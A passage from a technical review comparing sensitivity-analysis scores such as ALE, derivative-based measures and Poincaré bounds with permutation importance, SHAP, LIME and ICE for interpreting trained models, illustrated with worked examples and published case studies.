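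$$f_{1,\text{ALE}}(x_1) = \int^{x_1} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,\Big|\,x_1 = z\right]dz - \text{constant}.$$

In practice it uses finite differences, so it also works for decision trees:

1. Cut the range of $x_1$ into intervals that contain equal numbers of data points.
2. For each data point, run the model with $x_1$ at the left end of its interval and again at the right end, leaving the other inputs as observed.
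3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

ALE takes two model runs per data point, regardless of the number of intervals. A partial dependence plot, the older alternative, sets $x_1$ to every value on a grid for every data point. With 50 grid values, it takes 25 times as many runs, many of them at unrealistic combinations of inputs. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals per continuous input to plot each input's effect on a predicted log hazard.

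Apley tested ALE on 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true straight line for $x_1$ and parabola for $x_2$. The partial dependence plots were badly wrong because they relied on the tree's predictions in corners of the input space that contained no data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were of little use.

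Interactions make the curves harder to read. For $f = x_1x_2$ with standard normal inputs, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its average at a given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. The ALE curve is therefore $\rho x_1^2/2$ up to a constant. It is a parabola even though $f$ is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, because points with a high $x_1$ also tend to have a high $x_2$ if $\rho$ is positive. Apley prints $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, which is twice the centred curve given by the definition. Averaging the output itself at each $x_1$ and then centring gives the printed curve, but this mixes in the effect of $x_2$. Apley considers it unclear whether main effects mean much when inputs are dependent and interactions are strong.

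The variance of the ALE curve can serve as an importance score, but it misses interactions that average out. If $\rho = 0$ in the last example, the curve is flat. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the individual differences from step 2 and join one from each interval into a path. The score is the variance over all the paths and all the values of $x_1$. For independent uniform inputs and the model

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 2\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right),$$

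the slope in $x_1$ is $2x_2$, so the paths are straight lines with slopes between 0 and 2. Their variance is 1/9, which equals the total variance due to $x_1$, while the averaged curve gives only 1/12.

The result depends on how the analyst joins the differences into paths. The simplest rule puts the smallest difference from each interval in one path, the next smallest in another, and so on. In a jagged model such as a random forest, this groups errors of the same sign in the same path and inflates the score. Zhu and Apley's alternative joins points whose other inputs are similar, so more of the errors cancel.

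However, ALE doesn't solve the problem of copied inputs. The curve for $x_1$ has slope 1, 2 or 3 in the three equivalent models, because ALE still moves $x_1$ alone. ALE avoids predictions far from the data, but it cannot recover slopes that the data don't determine. Apley's test didn't have this problem because its inputs differed just enough to separate their effects.

### Poincaré inequalities for groups of inputs

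The variance bound itself can also be extended. Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, divides the inputs into blocks. Inputs within a block may depend on one another, but the blocks must be independent. If the inputs in a block are jointly normal with covariance matrix $V$, the total variance due to the block is at most

$$\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,C_{ij},$$

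where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs in the block, including each input paired with itself. The correlations enter through $V$, and the products of different slopes through $C$. For $x_1 + x_2$, the bound is exactly $2 + 2\rho$. For the ten small inputs in the screening example it is 0.91, again the exact value, whereas their $\nu$ values sum to only 0.1.

Inputs with other distributions can have the same kind of dependence as jointly normal inputs, known as a Gaussian copula. Heredia then converts each input to a standard normal one, adjusts the slopes and applies the same inequality. A separate inequality covers the Clayton copula, in which low values tend to occur together.

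Heredia tested the bounds on the simplified flood model with three correlated pairs of inputs: river flow and riverbed friction, the downstream and upstream riverbed levels, and the river's length and width. Each estimate used only 80 points. With Gaussian copulas, the new bounds were tighter than an earlier, unweighted inequality's for every block, both for the water's overflow and for the cost. The new bounds were close to the total indices except for the effect of dyke height on cost. Correlation cannot explain that exception because dyke height is a block of its own. With Clayton copulas, the bound for flow and friction was also loose, and some estimates were far too high because the weights grow without limit near the bottom of an input's range.

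To use these bounds, the analyst has to know which inputs are independent of each other and how the inputs within each block depend on one another. If every input is correlated with every other, Heredia's method leaves a single block, and the bound limits only the total output variance, which the analyst can estimate directly from the model runs. The bounds also cannot divide a block's variance among its inputs, but Shapley effects can, because they apply the Shapley value to the output variance itself. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, they give each input half the variance at every $\rho$. Lamboni is looking for general inequalities between Shapley effects and variance-based indices for dependent inputs.

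## How do the scores compare with permutation and Shapley methods on trained models?

Most analysts study which inputs a trained model uses without computing derivatives. Pizarroso and colleagues name permutation importance and SHAP as the usual choices. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one input's values across the dataset. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It calculates these shares, which can be negative, from the worth of each group of inputs. A group's worth is the average prediction when its inputs keep their values and the analyst redraws the rest from the data. Averaging the absolute shares over the dataset gives each input a global score.

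### A straight-line effect

The methods are easy to compare on a linear model. Suppose $x_i$ enters the model as $\beta x_i$, is independent of the other inputs, and has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the outcome is $f(x)$ plus noise, where $f$ is the model.

Suppose a model is linear in the input $x_i$, with coefficient $\beta$, and that $x_i$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared derivative $\nu_i$ is then $\beta^2$, and the input contributes $\beta^2\sigma^2$ to the output variance. Shuffling replaces $x_i$ with an independent value $x_i'$ and changes the prediction by $\beta(x_i' - x_i)$. The squared difference between two independent draws averages $2\sigma^2$, so the mean squared error rises by $2\beta^2\sigma^2$. The SHAP value is $\beta(x_i - m)$, and averaging its absolute value gives a global score of $|\beta|$ times the input's mean absolute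 deviation.

If the inputs are standardised and their distributions have the same shape, all these scores give the same ranking. Otherwise they can disagree completely, as in a model with these three inputs:

| Input | Slope | $\nu$ | Variance contribution | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 in one row out of 100, otherwise 0 | 12 | 144 | 1.43 | 2.85 | 0.24 |
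| Normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 20 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Input 3 ranks first by $\nu$, input 2 ranks first by permutation, and input 1 ranks first by SHAP. Multiplying each input's $\nu$ by that input's variance removes the disagreement with permutation. SHAP still differs because it averages absolute values, which gives less weight to a rare, large effect than averaging squares does.

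### Permutation importance and the total Sobol' index

The link with variance holds for non-linear models too. Let the outcome be $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero at every $x$, and let $x'$ be the row after shuffling $x_i$. The new error is $\varepsilon + f(x) - f(x')$. The noise is unrelated to the change in the prediction, so the cross term vanishes and the squared error rises by

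$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big] = 2D_i^{\text{tot}}.$$

The equality is the redraw formula, which requires independent inputs. Permutation importance is therefore twice the total variance due to the input, or $2D$ times its total Sobol' index. In the model $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, it is 0.67 for $x_1$ and 1.17 for $x_2$. The Poincaré inequality bounds it by $2C_P\nu_i$, so an input screened out for its small $\nu_i$ would also have low permutation importance.

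A fitted model is never exactly correct. If the true function is $g$ instead of $f$, the same calculation gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^{g}\,u_i^{f}\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the part of each function that contains $x_i$. For a linear effect with true slope $\beta$ and fitted slope $b$, this is $2b\beta\sigma^2$. Suppose a network has learned a slope of 0.5 from noise, and the true slope is zero. Then $\nu$ is 0.25, which correctly shows that the network uses the input. On new data the permutation importance is zero on average, which correctly shows that the input does not help. If the fitted slope has the wrong sign, permutation importance is negative.

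When inputs are correlated, permutation importance diverges from the total index but stays close to the derivative-based measure $\nu$. In the model $x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs, the permutation importance of each input is 2 regardless of the correlation, because shuffling one input removes its correlation with the other.

### How SHAP shares out an interaction

For independent inputs, SHAP divides each piece of the variance decomposition equally among the inputs in it:

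$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i} f_{ij} + \cdots$$

Permutation importance and $\nu$ count the whole interaction for every input involved, while SHAP splits it between them, so the rankings can differ. In the model $u_1 + 5u_2u_3$, $x_2$ scores about twice as high as $x_1$ by permutation (0.35 against 0.17) and by $\nu$ (2.08 against 1), but $x_1$ ranks first by mean absolute SHAP (0.25 against 0.16). An analyst deciding whether to fix $x_2$ needs the full count, since fixing it removes the whole interaction. SHAP's split is more suitable for dividing a prediction into parts that add up to it.

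### Occlusion, LIME and individual curves

Occlusion replaces an input, or a patch of an image, with a fixed value and records how the output changes. If the effect is linear and the replacement is the input's mean, the mean squared change is $\beta^2\sigma^2$. In general, the mean squared change is at least the total variance due to the input, because it is the mean squared error caused by fixing that input. Higgs and colleagues describe a climate study by Ham and colleagues (2023) in which masking patches of rainfall maps highlighted regions consistent with those from SHAP and integrated gradients.

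LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many randomly altered copies of one data point, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving closer copies more weight. If the alterations are normally distributed, the fitted coefficients are the original model's slopes averaged over those alterations, by the same lemma that SmoothHess uses. Averaging the squared coefficients over the data then gives $\nu$ if the alterations are very small, or the $\nu$ of a smoothed version of the model if they are larger.

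Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, measure sensitivity with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows the output as one input moves across its range and the other inputs keep the values of one data point. The average of these curves is the partial dependence plot. Its standard deviation is the square root of the first-order variance $D_i$, so it misses interactions that average out. The paper's method instead computes the standard deviation of each curve and averages those.

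Palar and colleagues prove that their score is never below the partial-dependence score for additively or multiplicatively separable functions. The triangle inequality extends this to any model with independent inputs, and their score is also at most the square root of $D_i^{\text{tot}}$. For $x_1$ in the model $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, the partial-dependence score is 0.29, their score is 0.48 and the square root of $D_i^{\text{tot}}$ is 0.58. Their score here equals the mean absolute derivative $\mu^*$ times the input's standard deviation, as it does for any model linear in that input. They compared their score with partial dependence, SHAP and Sobol' indices, but not with a derivative-based measure, on a test function, a wind-turbine fatigue problem and an airfoil, and concluded that it gives richer information than partial dependence.

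### What each method needs

The next table assumes 1,000 data points and eight inputs.

| Method | Change to the input | Gradients | True outcomes | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$, reverse mode | Very small | Yes | No | 4,000–6,000 |
| Permutation, one shuffle | Value from another row | No | Yes | 9,000 |
| Occlusion | Fixed value | No | No | 9,000 |
| LIME, 1,000 copies per point | Random, usually small | No | No | 1 million |
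| Exact SHAP, 100 background rows | Values from other rows, for every group of inputs | No | No | 25.6 million |

Exact SHAP needs so many runs because eight inputs form 256 groups, and each group requires an average over the background rows. Each additional input doubles the number of groups. KernelSHAP reduces the work by sampling groups and fitting a weighted regression. Duan and Ökten say the work still grows exponentially, but that is true only if the analyst includes every group. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly, so it is a natural choice for tree models, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere.

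Permutation importance is the only method here that needs true outcomes. Without them, an analyst can still permute an input and measure the mean squared change in the predictions, which, like $\nu$, describes only the model. If the inputs are independent, this quantity equals twice the total variance due to that input in the fitted model.

### House prices and a share price

Pizarroso and colleagues compared derivatives, SHAP and permutation on the test function $X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$, whose exact scores are known. The square root of $\nu$ is 2 for both $X_1$ and $X_2$, although $X_2$ contributes twice as much variance as $X_1$. Permutation gives $X_2$ a score of 8 and $X_1$ a score of 4, while their mean absolute SHAP values are 1.60 and 0.97. Permutation and SHAP both correctly give $X_3$ almost no importance, but Pizarroso and colleagues consider this a weakness of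 the two methods.

On California house prices, the three methods disagreed much more. The data describe neighbourhoods in the 1990 census, and the model was a neural network with one hidden layer and standardised inputs. The derivative-based method ranked longitude and latitude highest, followed by median income and household size. SHAP ranked the average number of bedrooms first and household size second, and gave location little importance. Permutation ranked house size and occupancy highest and gave both location inputs negative scores, which means that shuffling either one made the predictions more accurate.

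Pizarroso and colleagues preferred the derivatives because a map shows that the most expensive neighbourhoods lie on the coast near San Francisco and Los Angeles. The map is good evidence that real prices depend on location, but it does not show how much this network relied on location, which all three methods were supposed to measure.

The negative scores are a reason to doubt the network or the calculation. For a correct model, permutation importance is a mean square, so apart from sampling error it cannot be negative, even with correlated inputs. The derivatives and SHAP also disagree more than one would expect for standardised inputs, unless the network is very far from linear. Sampling error in SHAP is unlikely to be the cause. Pizarroso and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random rows to save time, and an average over that many rows has a standard error of about 3 per cent of the values'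 standard deviation. A simple check would be to shuffle latitude and longitude together, since the derivatives were misleading if the predictions hardly change.

Duan and Ökten compared their derivative-based Shapley value with SHAP on two datasets. The first was Amazon's share price from 2010 to 2016. A linear regression predicted the closing price from the day's opening, lowest and highest prices and the trading volume. Both methods ranked the highest price first, followed by the lowest price, the opening price and the volume, and both took about 0.2 seconds.

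This test could hardly have distinguished between the methods. In a linear model, the derivative-based formula ranks inputs by the sizes of their coefficients. Ordinary SHAP does the same when inputs have equal spread. The three prices have nearly equal spreads, and each has a correlation above 0.999 with the closing price. A linear model's slopes are also the same everywhere, so the 1,000 random points that Duan and Ökten used added no information beyond the coefficients.

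The second dataset had 489 records of Boston house prices with eight inputs. For a support vector regression, a smooth model, the derivative-based scores and KernelSHAP both put the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents in the top two places. They disagreed about third and fourth place when KernelSHAP used 50 background rows, but agreed when it used 490. With 490 rows, KernelSHAP took 3.7 hours, compared with 6.81 seconds for the derivatives.

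The derivative-based scores are faster to compute than KernelSHAP, but they take more model runs than permutation. Duan and Ökten used finite differences at 10,000 points, which takes 90,000 model runs, while shuffling each input in the dataset once takes about 4,400. Unlike a global score, KernelSHAP explains each house separately.

For the second model, gradient boosting, the rankings still differed with 490 rows. The derivatives ranked rooms first, then the pupil–teacher ratio, while KernelSHAP ranked the share of lower-status residents first. Distance to employment centres scored almost zero by derivatives but not by KernelSHAP. If the boosted model consisted of trees, as is usual, the derivative scores mean very little, because a step changes the model's output only if it crosses a jump. Duan and Ökten used steps of $10^{-6}$, and for a standardised normal input the chance that any of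 10,000 such steps crosses a particular jump is at most 0.4 per cent. Even with 300 jumps in an input, its score would depend on one or two chance crossings.

### A chaotic system with known slopes

In their Lorenz-63 study, Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the system's three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead. The network explains 99.99 per cent of the variance on test data. Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could also calculate the exact slope of each forecast with respect to each starting variable without using the network, so they did not have to judge explanations by intuition.

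They built three reference answers from these exact slopes. One was the slopes themselves. Another multiplied each slope by the variable's current value. The third put them into the integrated-gradients formula, with the system's mean state as baseline. They compared the references with seven methods at 500 states:

- The network's plain slopes correspond to the first reference.
- Input×gradient, which multiplies each slope by the input's value, corresponds to the second. So do three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.
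- Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, both with the mean state as baseline, correspond to the third.

| Agreement with | Its own reference | A different reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the effect | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Size of the effect (correlation) | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The figures for magnitude exclude one version of relevance propagation, which discards negative contributions and did worse. With signs included, the plain slopes were almost uncorrelated with the input×gradient group (−0.08 to 0.02).

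Each reference applies the same formula as its corresponding methods, but to the true slopes instead of the network's. A network with perfect slopes would therefore agree perfectly with the references for both plain slopes and input×gradient, even though these two methods disagree with each other. The high values in the table show that this network's slopes are mostly right, and the low ones show that the formulas measure different things. The experiment cannot show which formula is best, and Higgs and colleagues do not claim that it does. The experiment also leaves out permutation importance and LIME.

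More surprisingly, the explanations agreed least with their references inside the two lobes of the system, where the network forecast best. Disturbances there do not grow quickly, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. Near the centre, small disturbances grow fast in some directions, and the network had learned those directions. As growth became more uneven between directions, explanation error fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, while forecast error rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

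Part of this pattern may arise because Higgs and colleagues measured error as the angle between the network's answer and the reference, and a given absolute error changes that angle less where the slopes are large. Still, the result supports Klyne and Shah's warning that a model can predict well but have poor derivatives. It is also mildly reassuring about $\nu$, because squaring the slopes gives most of the weight to the steep region, where this network's slopes were most accurate.

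Weather forecasting allows a similar check on much larger networks, because some physics-based models also supply derivatives. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the derivatives of a network and a physical model pointed to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that another network exaggerated the effect of moisture tenfold. Its derivatives were numerically exact, so the error came from what the network had learned.

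### Steep inputs that hardly affect accuracy

An input can have a large slope without contributing much to a model's accuracy. Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, where they trained networks to classify three-dimensional mathematical spaces from long series of integers. The networks reached balanced accuracies of 92 to 98 per cent on six tasks. To find out what the networks had learned, the team described each space by ten features, such as the largest integer in its series and the average gap between non-zero terms. They trained a second network to predict the classifier's raw scores from these features, then ranked the features by a gradient-based saliency score, permutation importance and SHAP.

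In one task, saliency ranked the largest integer second, while permutation and SHAP did not rank it in their top three. Tests with single features also did not support ranking it highly. Robinson and colleagues conclude that saliency measures local sensitivity, and that permutation and SHAP better indicate what the model relies on overall.

A small calculation shows how this can happen with $\nu$. The largest integer has a few enormous values, which inflate its standard deviation, so the ordinary values lie very close together after standardisation. Suppose they spread evenly over a range of 0.1, where the model has a slope of 5, and the model is flat beyond that range. Then $\nu$ is about 25, but the output changes by only 0.5 across the range, and permutation importance is about 0.04. By comparison, a standard normal input with a constant slope of 1 has a $\nu$ of only 1 but a permutation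 importance of 2.

Robinson and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence about $\nu$. Their saliency score multiplies the gradient for each hidden unit by that unit's activation, which extreme input values can make very large. The rankings also describe the second network, whose predictions explained 19 to 73 per cent of the variance in the classifier's scores on held-out data, depending on the task. In the task with the best fit, all three methods ranked the average gap first.

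The team also tested whether saliency favours features with extreme values. In five of the six tasks, saliency tended to rank these features higher than the other two methods did, but in most tasks all three methods tended to rank them low.

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, compared methods from engineering on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. They ranked the 784 pixels by each method and measured how accurately the digits could still be classified from the highest-ranked pixels alone. Morris's elementary effects and the total Sobol' index did best. The methods differed most with only 84 pixels, where Morris came first. Sadeghi and Matwin describe the results of $\nu$ as substantially inconsistent.

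The Morris method's large steps may have helped, because they can cross regions where a confident classifier's output is flat. But the test gives higher scores to sets of pixels that are informative together, whether or not the network used them. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a method that correctly identified a tight cluster of influential pixels could score lower than one that selected pixels spread across the image.

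### Is interpretation a form of sensitivity analysis?

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a trained model is a form of sensitivity analysis. A trained model, like a simulator, turns inputs into outputs, and every interpretation method measures how some output responds to some change. For SHAP and LIME that output is the prediction, and for permutation importance it is the model's performance. Varying the training settings and recording the resulting accuracy also fits this description. They conclude that each field can use the other's methods, so derivative-based measures can explain networks and SHAP can explain physical simulators.

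The equality between permutation importance and twice the total variance supports them, since machine learning and sensitivity analysis arrived at the same quantity by different routes. So does their complaint that machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's true importance and often lets the method define it. Sensitivity analysts usually state a purpose first, such as finding inputs to fix or inputs to measure better, and choose a score to suit it. The California comparison would have been easier to judge if it had stated such a purpose. Practice has been slow to follow, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* still describes research on surrogate models and on explainable AI as largely separate in 2026.

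Higgs and colleagues stress that a slope describes the model at one point and needs no reference, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients compare a prediction with a reference prediction, so their results depend on the reference chosen. They cite a network that Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) trained to predict the average global temperature from a temperature map. When the reference was a map of zeros, the explanation for one prediction highlighted the tropics and subtropics, because it had to account for 15.4°C instead of 0°C. When the reference was the climate of 1850–1880, the explanation highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, which explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period.

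The two positions are compatible because Scholbeck and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean the response to any change, while Higgs and colleagues use it only for the response to a very small one. The broad meaning works well for global scores, since $\nu$ and permutation importance both come from mean squared changes in the output and differ mainly in the size of the input change. The narrow meaning is more useful for a single prediction because it distinguishes slopes from explanations that depend on a reference.
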